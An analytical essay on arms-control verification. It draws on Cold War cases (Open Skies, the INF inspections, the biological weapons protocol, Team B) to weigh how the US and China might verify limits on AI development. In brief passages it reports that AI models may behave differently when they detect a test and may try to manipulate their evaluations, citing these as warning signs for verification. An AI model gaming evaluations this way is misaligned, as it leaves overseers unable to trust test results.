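An official who would become more suspicious of a rival after seeing a gap in its records should become less suspicious after a year without one. Suppose a gap has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a given year if the rival is cheating and a 20 per cent chance if it is honest. An official who starts out 70 per cent sure that the rival is cheating, and would move to 82 per cent on seeing a gap, must fall to about 64 per cent if the year passes without one. Someone who treats a gap as proof of cheating and a clean record as proof of clever cheating learns nothing from the monitors. Jervis, quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, advises people debating policy towards an adversary to ask themselves what behaviour they would accept as evidence against their own view.

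### American suspicions of China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), Dodge and Hochberg apply something close to the deterrence model to China. They claim that Beijing strongly prefers international AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it "intends to cheat", because it expects American companies to obey a treaty and can make sure that Chinese ones don't. The second is that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips and manufacturing tools and to develop AI as fast as it can.

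Their evidence about China itself comes mostly from trade. They argue that Beijing has enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to escape the obligations. This bears on whether China would keep a promise, although breaking a trade rule carries different risks from breaking a security agreement. Their main arms control cases are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. By their own account, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it, so the German case shows a failure to punish cheating rather than a failure to detect it.

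They also describe a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's AI to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded against roughly four. The operation is evidence that China will use AI against foreign targets, but they don't identify any agreement that it broke. China's position as the follower doesn't show that it intends to cheat either. A country that is behind could want a limit and obey it, because the limit would stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

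Events in September 2026 partly tested their claim. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing", which meant deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development, first by American companies and eventually with China. A government that wanted limits so that it could cheat on them had some reason to welcome the idea. But according to the Trivium China Podcast, produced by an advisory firm that follows Chinese policy, Beijing issued a diplomatic statement rejecting a coordinated slowdown with the United States or its AI companies. This is weak evidence against the claim that Beijing strongly prefers AI arms control, because the Trump administration had also rejected pacing and Beijing had no actual offer to accept. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence for that preference is also weak. The 2025 Chinese plan they cite proposes cooperation, technology sharing and a new international organisation,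 and they mention no cap on development in it.

If China accepted inspections that would probably expose a forbidden training run, that would be much stronger evidence that it did not intend to cheat, since a state that did would be expected to resist them. But Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is almost impossible against an adversary, and they call multilateral AI governance an "attack vector". It is hard to see what Beijing could do within an agreement to change their minds.

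### Chinese suspicions of the United States

Public Chinese responses to pacing questioned American motives. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, said on the Trivium China Podcast that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, had published an opinion piece calling Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", and that *Global Times*, another state outlet, had also questioned his motives. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that discussed some of the existential risks of AI and obliquely criticised American AI companies as hypocritical. Schaefer thinks China takes the risks seriously but refuses to accept that its own progress is the problem. The Chinese statements were public, so they are better evidence of the position Beijing wanted to take than of its leaders' private beliefs.

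Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing gave a fuller version of the argument a month before Amodei's proposal. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) accepts that advanced models pose real dangers but argues that American safety terms such as "responsible scaling" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. Dong's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic first released only to selected institutions. In Dong's view, access to such models depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records.

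American conduct gives this reading some support. Dodge and Hochberg openly recommend using chip controls to create an advantage over China, and Treasury secretary Bessent has said he wants American laboratories to keep their lead. Their article therefore gives a suspicious reader in Beijing reason to distrust American proposals, just as Dodge and Hochberg have reason to distrust Chinese ones because of Beijing's trade record.

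An episode in June 2026 is harder to interpret. Dodge and Hochberg report that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, supposedly because researchers had shown how to defeat the models' safeguards, and that the company withdrew them from public release. They say that Anthropic's AI system Claude largely wrote the section containing this account. The order hurt a leading American company, which doesn't fit the idea that safety rules exist to protect such companies. But the government used an export control to do it, so someone who already thought that safety was a cover for holding China back could see it as further proof. The United States would provide clearer evidence against the Chinese reading if it slowed a valuable training run while ahead and let Chinese monitors confirm it.

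### Agreements without trust

Dong wants governments to stop treating trust as a condition for cooperation. Outside experts would test a model's most dangerous capabilities before its release, and tamper-evident records would show what it did afterwards. Dong argues that Cold War arms control also went ahead without trust. The missile limits of the early 1970s, which relied on satellites for verification, support this claim. The more intrusive inspections of 1987 are weaker evidence, because Soviet leaders had already come to see inspectors as less of a threat.

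Dong's tests could show that a declared model was safe but wouldn't find one that a government had kept secret, so they address only part of what each side fears. Dong does say that verification must assume attempts at evasion, and warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test. The proposal will look less sincere if Chinese developers refuse the independent tests that Dong wants for American models.

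Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact based on early warning signs. These might include a rapid increase in AI research done by AI systems on their own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing power. When the agreed signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified work. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who previously chaired Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each country is better off complying.

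This restates in words the standard for a rival that seeks gain, *d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *P*). A government applying it need not believe in the rival's goodwill, but must still estimate how much the rival would gain by cheating. Officials who think Beijing or Washington would risk almost anything to lead in AI will doubt that any available penalty is large enough. Wagman answers that neither country benefits from losing control of a dangerous system. That is a larger common interest than the deterrence model allows for, and either government's refusal to agree on even one warning sign would be evidence against it. Most of her warning signs would also appear first inside a laboratory, where a rival could see them only with permission from the developer or its government.

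## Open and closed societies

How much a government can learn without its rival's permission depends on how open the rival's society is, as well as on the technology. A standard American reason for demanding inspections during the Cold War was that the Soviet Union could read about American weapons in the newspapers, while Americans could not learn about Soviet weapons that way.

### The openness argument

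The argument has four premises:

1. A government will join an agreement only if it expects to detect cheating with some minimum probability.
2. An open society reveals much of what its government does, through its press, legislature, courts and whistleblowers.
3. A closed society reveals little.
4. Inspectors can supply information that a state can't get in other ways.

An open state needs to inspect a closed rival more than the rival needs to inspect it. Suppose both governments want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The closed state reaches 70 per cent by reading its rival's newspapers and using satellites, while the open state has only satellites and reaches 40 per cent. Inspections must then add 10 percentage points for the closed state and 40 for the open one.

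The Heritage Foundation argued in August 1987 that Moscow could check American compliance by following the media, public debate and congressional hearings, whereas Soviet secrecy and past violations left Washington without similar confidence in Soviet compliance. It also claimed that the American political system forced Washington to keep its agreements. The point about the media and hearings concerns *d*, the probability of detection. The claim about the political system concerns *q*, the probability of cheating, which could be high even in a state that is easy to watch.

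Soviet secrecy could also support the opposite policy of limiting only what satellites and other remote sensors could check. In an internal CIA (1985) note, an official asked why Washington would want limits so sweeping that they required on-site inspection of a state "neurotic about secrecy and deception".

Nobody disputed that the United States gave away far more information than the Soviet Union. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* lists defence budgets, congressional hearings, leaks and trade-journal advertisements among the sources open to Soviet analysts. But it considers the resulting intelligence gap exaggerated, and quotes former CIA director William Colby as saying that the United States had learned to penetrate Soviet secrecy. It gives more weight to the difference in how many people needed reassurance. In Moscow this was a handful of leaders, while in Washington it was a large,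 divided political class.

The negotiating record fits the openness argument only roughly. By SIPRI's count, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive monitoring, as did six of nine Soviet ones. American officials who claimed that Moscow had never been willing to discuss on-site inspection were therefore wrong. The counts don't show how many proposals were serious. President Richard Nixon, for example, told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, although he must have known the demand had little chance of success.

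The two governments also disagreed about what should come first. Washington wanted a working system of control before it gave anything up, and Moscow wanted agreement on disarmament before it discussed control. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. An American could have answered that there was no point in agreeing to disarm if nobody knew how to make the agreement last.

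### Open Skies and the charge of espionage

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. He explained the idea, later known as Open Skies, to Khrushchev at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only help intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, and would leave armaments as they were.

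Eisenhower then told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides, but in his example it helped one army attack another.

The Soviet objection was well founded. According to SIPRI, documents show that American leaders sincerely feared a surprise attack, which the flights could have made less likely. They also show that by 1955 the United States had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where to aim them. The same photographs could have met both needs. The Soviet Union would also have learned less from equal access, because much of what its pilots would have photographed was already public. The openness argument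 therefore implies that the more an open state needs to inspect a closed one, the more the closed state has to lose from exchanging inspections.

A State Department history describes Khrushchev's refusal as a continuation of the Soviet policy of rejecting international inspections "in any form". That description is hard to reconcile with a proposal the Soviet delegation to the UN disarmament talks had made ten weeks earlier, on 10 May. It called for international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, operating from the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate welcomed the change, though he thought the plan still fell short of the minimum needed for safety. Washington then broke off the talks, withdrew its own earlier positions and put forward Open Skies. Observers at railway junctions could have seen an army mobilising without photographing every base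 in the country, so the Soviet plan offered some warning of an attack while exposing fewer secrets. The two governments never negotiated far enough to establish whether the Soviet offer was sincere.

Soviet leaders also had a domestic reason for secrecy. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) says that Soviet leaders expected openness towards Western audiences to make their own citizens doubt the system's authority. Even basic figures were sensitive. When the Soviet delegation handed over official numbers of bombers and missile launchers in the late 1970s, its head, Vladimir Semyonov, told his American counterpart that they had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history", and added that this might not be a bad thing.

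### Secrecy as a weaker state's protection

A state with few weapons has a military reason to hide them, even if its politics become more open. Suppose inspections allowed each of two rivals to find and destroy 95 per cent of the other's missiles in a surprise attack. A state with 1,000 missiles would have 50 left for retaliation, and a state with 20 would have one. The smaller state may depend on its rival being unsure where its missiles are or how many it has.

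Chinese arguments about nuclear transparency have often started from this inequality. *Transparency Conceals Fear* (2010), a translated commentary from Watching America, holds that small nuclear powers always keep the details of their programmes secret, and that China does the same because it maintains only a small force for counter-attack. A single commentary is weak evidence of official policy, but concern about American superiority also appears in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection by Chinese experts. One contributor, Liu Chong, argues that the United States is more likely to try nuclear blackmail because of its huge advantage in nuclear forces. He recommends a shared commitment not to use nuclear weapons first or to attack each other's nuclear weapons. Like the Soviet negotiators of the 1950s, he emphasises pledges about the use of weapons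 over inspections.

If secrecy mainly protects a small force, China should become more open as its weapons become harder to destroy. It did become somewhat more open. Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, named transparency as one of the two areas where Chinese nuclear policy had changed most obviously, although Li (2016) added that China needed to organise its disclosures more systematically. APLN's *China's Nuclear Policy* (2020) described transparency as improving in a "subtle and gradual way" while China made limited efforts to help its small force survive an attack.

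In 2014 China disclosed less about its nuclear forces than any other permanent member of the UN Security Council, according to The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014). The Heritage Foundation's *Peering Behind China's Nuclear "Great Wall of Secrecy"* complains that Beijing has since expanded its arsenal while keeping the details extremely opaque. In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years, and Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected it to disappoint readers who wanted more detail. A state that wants to threaten others has a reason to display its weapons, and Rust warned that an end to Chinese secrecy might be a bad sign because it could mean that China was giving up its defensive posture.

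Beijing still presents itself as the weaker party. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and President Trump called for a new one that would include China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China's nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as America's and that it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to expect it to join talks at this stage, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*. If weakness really explains Chinese secrecy, Beijing should become more willing to disclose as the gap narrows, but so far its arsenal seems to have grown faster than its openness.

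### Inspection anywhere, until Moscow agreed

In 1987, during negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the closed Soviet Union offered to open up, and the more open United States realized that it had secrets to protect too. That March the United States proposed that inspectors could visit suspect facilities at short notice and that neither side could refuse. Each country would also station about 200 people at between six and 14 missile sites in the other. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, an American official said that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. He didn't expect them to, because Washington would then ask to see KGB headquarters, and the Soviets had more to lose.

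Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package. But in April the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Secretary of State George Shultz a verification system that went beyond what Washington was prepared to accept, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks. In July he agreed to eliminate these missiles worldwide, although the earlier plan had let each side keep 100 warheads.

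In August Washington cut back its demands, dropping the resident inspectors at missile factories and providing for far fewer surprise visits. The State Department explained that a total ban was easier to check than a limit of 100 warheads. This has some merit, because under a total ban the discovery of a single missile proves a violation. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* also quotes the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who worried that the Soviets would use inspections to acquire technology "not connected in any way with arms agreements". European allies had also raised questions about inspections on their territory. A State Department spokeswoman said that the new plan still allowed surprise inspections wherever one side suspected illegal activity, but the Heritage Foundation reported that they would cover only a handful of declared sites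 chosen in advance.

Time quotes a Soviet spokesman, Gennadi Gerasimov, praising the softer American position. But by November, Soviet negotiators wanted more intrusive measures than the Americans did on some of the remaining points, as the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact to 'Tilt' to Stiff Verification* reported. Washington had claimed in August that a total ban would make factory inspections unnecessary. Three months later, the final bargain let Soviet inspectors into an American ballistic missile plant and a factory that made launchers for cruise missiles, in return for access to comparable Soviet plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987).

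The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange data on their missiles. It allowed short-notice inspections at related sites during the three years in which they destroyed the weapons and for ten years afterwards, according to a document from the Reagan Library (1988). Each side could make 10 to 20 of these inspections a year, with teams of ten. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* quotes verification expert Michael Krepon as saying that inspectors could obviously collect unrelated intelligence, but both governments had decided that the benefits were worth the risk. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

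Soviet society was still much more closed than American society in August 1987, so Gorbachev's offer should have been entirely welcome if Washington had wanted inspections only because it couldn't see into Soviet society. Washington had risked little by demanding unlimited access as long as Moscow was likely to refuse. The move to a total ban explains part of the retreat, and Weinberger's worry explains much of the rest. A country can publish its defence budget and still keep its weapons plants secret. Colby had anticipated the problem when he told a senator, who had suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defence plants, that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not like to see "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

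### The biological weapons protocol

In 2001 the United States refused inspections that many other countries wanted. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification system, and negotiators in Geneva had spent six and a half years on a protocol to add one. About fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, supported concluding the talks, according to the Acronym Institute. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that Washington couldn't support the draft even with changes. He also ruled out further efforts to negotiate such an agreement (Rissanen 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*).

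According to the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant to biological weapons. States would declare an almost random selection of these, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those declared. Mahley argued that most visits would take place in countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be hiding a weapons programme. The US government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information.

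Visits would also put commercial secrets at risk, because a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market and its equipment layout can reveal how the company achieves its efficiency. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose if inspectors exposed its defences. In terms of the formula, Mahley was saying that the protocol would hardly raise *d* but would impose a large cost of inspection (*C*), with the largest share falling on the United States.

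Not everyone in Washington agreed. Two weeks earlier, a former American ambassador named Leonard had told a congressional hearing that completing the imperfect protocol would serve American interests and improve the country's security (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). But Mahley's technical case was more than an excuse for avoiding inspectors. He said the United States still supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors regularly visit declared chemical plants, because relatively few plants make the dangerous ingredients and they are easy to recognise.

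American tolerance was also much higher in the past. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledged that the biological convention was difficult to verify, "particularly in countries with relatively closed societies". It supported the convention anyway because it doubted that biological weapons were useful enough to affect the military balance. In other words, it judged that *L*, the loss from a missed violation, was small. The United States was an open society throughout, so openness can't explain why it accepted a ban without inspections in the 1970s and later complained that the ban lacked effective verification.

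### Violations, elections and withdrawals

The claim that open states are more likely to keep their agreements is harder to test. A count of known violations would favour closed states, because journalists and opposition politicians expose cheating in open ones. Governments also tend to sign treaties they already expect to obey, so a good record may show only that the treaty required little of them.

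The best-known violations support American suspicions of closed states. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Heritage Foundation, American intelligence missed the construction for about 18 months. The Soviet Union also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while belonging to the convention that banned such weapons. It would have been much harder to hide a programme of that size for so long in a country with a free press. But Soviet cheating did not end arms control. Egel and Vaynman point out that Washington negotiated the INF Treaty and START I while earlier Soviet violations were unresolved.

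An open state can still disappoint its partners by openly rejecting or leaving agreements. The United States signed the SALT II limits on long-range weapons in 1979 but never ratified them. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which was based on Eisenhower's idea, in 2020. It also left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after concluding it. Withdrawal isn't cheating, and Russian violations gave the United States grounds for leaving the INF and Open Skies treaties. The ABM withdrawal is the clearest example of a new president abandoning a limit because he wanted the weapons it restricted.

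A closed state may therefore worry less about secret American violations than about the next American election. Inspectors can't reduce the risk that a new president will leave the agreement. If the agreement ends early, the closed state loses its benefits, but its rival keeps whatever the inspectors have learned. In the first worked example, a government expected a gain (*B*) of 10 from the agreement and a cost (*C*) of 2 from inspections, and its tolerance for undetected cheating was 40 per cent. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that its partner will leave before the agreement produces any benefit, its expected gain falls to 6, its net gain falls to 4, and its tolerance halves to 20 per cent. An AI limit that Trump and Xi signed now would have to survive the arrival of a new American president in January 2029.

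Closed states can change course too. Soviet policy on inspections changed radically under Gorbachev without an election, and a less cooperative successor could have reversed it just as quickly. In the United States, by contrast, opposition candidates often announce in advance which agreements they intend to leave.

### Which country's AI is easier to watch

AI complicates the usual contrast between open and closed societies. The leading American companies keep their training methods secret and do not release their best models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. American researchers can therefore download a Chinese model and examine it in detail, while Chinese researchers can at most send questions to the best American models, if the companies allow them access.

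Published weights reveal much less about whether a developer has obeyed a cap on training compute. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with the file can count the weights, but outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for the number of tokens. If the true number was five times the reported one, the run was also five times as large as it appeared. A developer that had secretly broken the cap could also keep the forbidden model unpublished.

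American AI companies are secretive, but they operate in an open society. Their employees talk to journalists, their investors expect figures, and their data centres need planning permission. Much of what Dodge and Hochberg wrote about the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was available to any reader in Beijing within weeks. A Chinese analyst can probably locate most large American data centres without a spy, while an American analyst would find it harder to do the same in China. These sources would be much less useful for learning about a classified government project, whose staff could go to prison for describing it.

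Which country needs more inspection therefore depends on what an agreement limits. The traditional argument holds fairly well for a cap on the number of chips, where the United States would need more access to China than China would need to the United States. China might need more access under a rule that developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, because its experts can't examine the best American models without permission. To enforce a cap on training compute, both governments would have to learn what the chips in each other's data centres were doing. American companies would probably have more valuable methods to protect, which would give the United States a similar reason to refuse inspectors to the one it had in 2001.

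## Worst-case estimates and the Team B exercise

A government that can't see everything a rival is doing has to make assumptions about the rest. A worst-case estimate assumes the rival is doing the worst it could be doing, rather than what it is most likely doing. The best-known American example is the Team B exercise of 1976, in which a group of outsiders re-examined the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and concluded that the threat was much graver than the official analysts had judged.

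### Who ordered it and who took part

Each year the CIA and the other intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet forces for nuclear war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought these estimates understated the growth of Soviet forces. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Gerald Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put off the request. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

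Accounts differ on why Bush agreed to the exercise. *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn, 1993) describes it as a concession to the right wing of Ford's party in an election year. *Team B* (Pipes, 1986) quotes the board's executive secretary as saying that an internal CIA study of the agency's record over ten years was so damning that Bush had no choice. Both explanations could be true.

There were three outside teams. Two studied technical questions, Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, and the Senate committee thought their work the most rewarding part of the exercise. The name Team B usually refers to the third, which studied Soviet strategic objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Pipes chose two members from a CIA list and proposed nine more, of whom the agency accepted seven. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Daniel Graham,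 who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The team's own report, declassified by the CIA as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers picked people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

The team received the same intelligence as the CIA's analysts and had at most twelve weeks to study it. It had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates indicated. Pipes asked whether he should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative, and officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimates. The team was therefore looking for conclusions the evidence could support, which may be quite different from the most probable ones.

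Team B decided that there was a good case that Soviet leaders sought global dominance, did not regard nuclear war as suicidal and were building forces that could fight and win one. It warned that they might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly, and that a shorter-term threat might peak between about 1980 and 1983. Team B argued that the official analysts had missed this mainly because of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. It did not assess whether the Soviet Union would succeed, and it acknowledged a great deal of evidence that Moscow was having difficulty carrying out its policies.

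### Inferring capability from intent

Much of the report's reasoning is circular. Team B took the scale of Soviet military programmes as evidence that Moscow wanted superiority, then used that presumed aim to interpret programmes whose purpose was unclear. It interpreted even apparent restraint in the same way. In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to limit its missile defences, which might suggest that it accepted being vulnerable to retaliation. Team B noted that Soviet spending on civil defence had risen at about the time the treaty became achievable. It inferred that Moscow had probably given up competing in missile defence, where it expected to lose, so that it could win in shelters and evacuation planning.

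The same reasoning led Team B furthest from the evidence on American missile submarines. The official estimate gave the Soviet Union little chance of being able to find and track them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B argued that destroying these submarines must be one of Moscow's highest priorities, that Soviet scientists had worked on the problem since the late 1950s, and that they had spent heavily on "non-acoustic" methods, which look for traces other than sound, such as a submarine's magnetic field or wake. Team B knew of no working system, but it found this absence "difficult to understand" given the effort, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more.

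The passage leaves out the simpler explanation that the research had failed. Finding no sign of a working system should have made one seem less likely, just as a year of clean data-centre records should reduce suspicion of a rival. If American intelligence had no chance of noticing such a system, the estimate should have stayed the same. Heavy spending is a reason to start with a higher estimate, but the lack of visible results isn't a reason to raise it further.

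Team B's objection to the confidence of the official forecast was better founded. American scientists had done little work on non-acoustic detection, and the official estimates admitted that information about the Soviet research was poor. Team B's recommendation of a thorough review by scientists with no stake in the outcome was a sensible response to this uncertainty.

### What later became known

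Team B's most precise forecast concerned the Backfire, a Soviet bomber. Just over 20 were in service in 1976, and the team expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". Cahn puts the actual number in 1984 at 235. Unlike the forecast, her figure excludes bombers that had crashed or been retired, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of 265. Reaching 500 would have required nearly 70 new bombers a year, and the actual increase was about 30 a year. Some of the error may be due to arms control, because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, promised in 1979 to hold production to 30 a year.

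The forecast mattered because Team B used it as evidence of intent. The team accepted that some signs suggested the Backfire was meant for targets in Europe and China: the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft, and Backfire crews had practised little refuelling and flown fairly short missions. But it argued that 500 Backfires, together with a new strike aircraft, would be too many for those targets alone, and so inferred Soviet aims from bombers that nobody had built. To show that a bomber of limited range could still be a strategic weapon, the team pointed out that the United States planned to use its own FB-111 against Soviet targets. It was arguing from American practice, even though it named mirror-imaging in the same report as perhaps the gravest flaw in the official estimates.

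Later evidence also counted against some of Team B's other claims. According to Cahn, a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that no undetectable anti-submarine system was even in prospect in 1993. Team B also wrote that it was hard to overestimate the size of the Soviet effort on lasers and particle beams for missile defence. One of its briefers, General George Keegan, had identified one site as a test centre for particle-beam weapons, but Cahn writes that the Soviet Union used it to test nuclear-powered rocket engines. Cahn also cites the auditors' finding that American officials overestimated Soviet air defences against bombers. This is weaker evidence against Team B because its main claim about these defences was that they might also stop missiles.

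Team B expected the civilian economy to place no limit on Soviet nuclear forces. But growth in Soviet military spending was starting to slow as the team wrote, according to Cahn's later book, quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*. The team also claimed that insecurity played a much smaller part in Soviet thinking than Americans supposed. In later interviews summarised by the History News Network, Soviet officials recalled feeling insecure even when they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, because they thought American intentions were aggressive. The interviews don't settle the matter, since former officials have an obvious motive for remembering themselves as frightened instead of ambitious, but they suggest that the Soviet Union may have been both greedy and insecure, a kind of rival that Glaser thought the usual models left out.

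### The case for Team B

The official estimates had also contained serious mistakes. In 1964 intelligence analysts saw no reason to think the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of intercontinental missiles, but by 1968 they were predicting that it would soon have more. Pipes recalls that the CIA also raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 per cent of national income to 11–13 per cent shortly before the exercise, although Cahn considers some of the agency's spending estimates exaggerated. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, objected that the Senate committee had criticised Team B's procedures without judging which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that an estimate should be judged above all by its accuracy.

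Mirror-imaging was a real weakness. A satellite photograph of a missile doesn't show what its owner wants it for. Pipes compares this with someone buying a knife, which means one thing if the buyer is a chef and another if he leads a street gang. An analyst who avoids the question of purpose will usually answer it anyway, without noticing, by imagining what an American would do. But showing that Soviet leaders didn't think like Americans was not enough to show that they were planning conquest. Pipes could also point to Soviet military journals that discussed how to win a nuclear war, but officers everywhere plan to win the wars they might have to fight. Cahn notes that Team B translated the title of an eighteenth-century Russian military manual as the "science of conquest", when it means the science of winning.

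Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator, defended the one-sided membership. He thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the official analysts if the purpose was to discover why those analysts had gone wrong. He added that a team of sceptics would have been just as useful in 1962, after American fears of a Soviet lead in missiles had proved false. The committee agreed that outsiders should review the estimates, but thought the choice of members had predetermined this team's conclusions. Another Democrat, Gary Hart, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to force a bleaker estimate. He accepted that worst-case analysis had some value, but wanted the official estimate to give the director's best judgment of what was likely.

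Opinion on Team B remains divided. A draft official review from February 1977, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, set out to decide whether to revere the report, discard it or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The encyclopaedia article *Team B* quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff's verdict that virtually all of the team's criticisms proved wrong. That verdict seems too sweeping, given the official record on missile numbers in the 1960s. Garthoff's chapter *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, published by the CIA, adds that official estimates already included worst-case judgments alongside the most likely ones, or sometimes in place of them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing errors that persist in American assessments of adversaries.

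The exercise was worth doing as a test of the official analysts' assumptions. It went wrong when the alternative case, which the team had been asked to make as strong as possible, became an estimate of what the Soviet Union was actually doing.

### Possible and probable cheating

The same step can turn a worst-case estimate into a demand for verification. Team B worried about the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile, because it shared its first two stages with the SS-16, an intercontinental one. The Soviet Union could add a third stage to its SS-20s, and under a cover the two missiles would look identical on their launchers. Negotiators could address this specific danger, which followed from the missiles' known design. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying the SS-16, and from making its third stage.

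Inspections can't satisfy a negotiator who must rule out every conceivable violation. Each inspection covers only certain places and certain methods of evasion, and someone can always suggest another place or a better method. If the negotiator also takes finding nothing as a sign of skilful concealment, no number of clean inspections will be enough.

The expected loss in the acceptance formula, *q*(1 − *d*)*L*, is meant to reflect how likely undetected cheating is. A government that treats every possible violation as a real one instead assumes, in effect, that the rival will cheat (*q* = 1) and that the monitors will miss it (*d* = 0), so the expected loss becomes *L*. With the earlier figures of 8 for the net gain and 100 for *L*, it would refuse to join whether its monitors were 50 or 99 per cent reliable, and would join only if detection were certain.

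A government can be very cautious without reasoning like this. Suppose it puts *q* at 0.2 but thinks a missed violation would do ten times as much damage, so that *L* is 1,000. Its tolerance is 8 divided by 200, or 4 per cent, so it needs a detection probability of at least 96 per cent. Few verification systems could meet that standard. But if engineers raised the detection probability from 90 to 97 per cent, this government would join, and if it learned that the rival was less likely to cheat, it would accept weaker monitors. A standard this strict could be reasonable for an AI system that might give its owner lasting power over everyone else.

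Weinberger, the former defence secretary, rejected the distinction. "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business," he said when the auditors' report appeared, because "you can't afford to be wrong". His rule makes some sense for a government deciding how many missiles to buy, since buying too many mostly wastes money. It is less helpful for deciding whether to sign an agreement, because refusing also has a worst case. A government that rejects an AI limit because its rival might secretly train a forbidden system leaves the rival free to train that system openly. To apply Weinberger's rule consistently, the government would have to compare the worst outcome under the agreement with the worst outcome without it.

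### A claim about hidden chips

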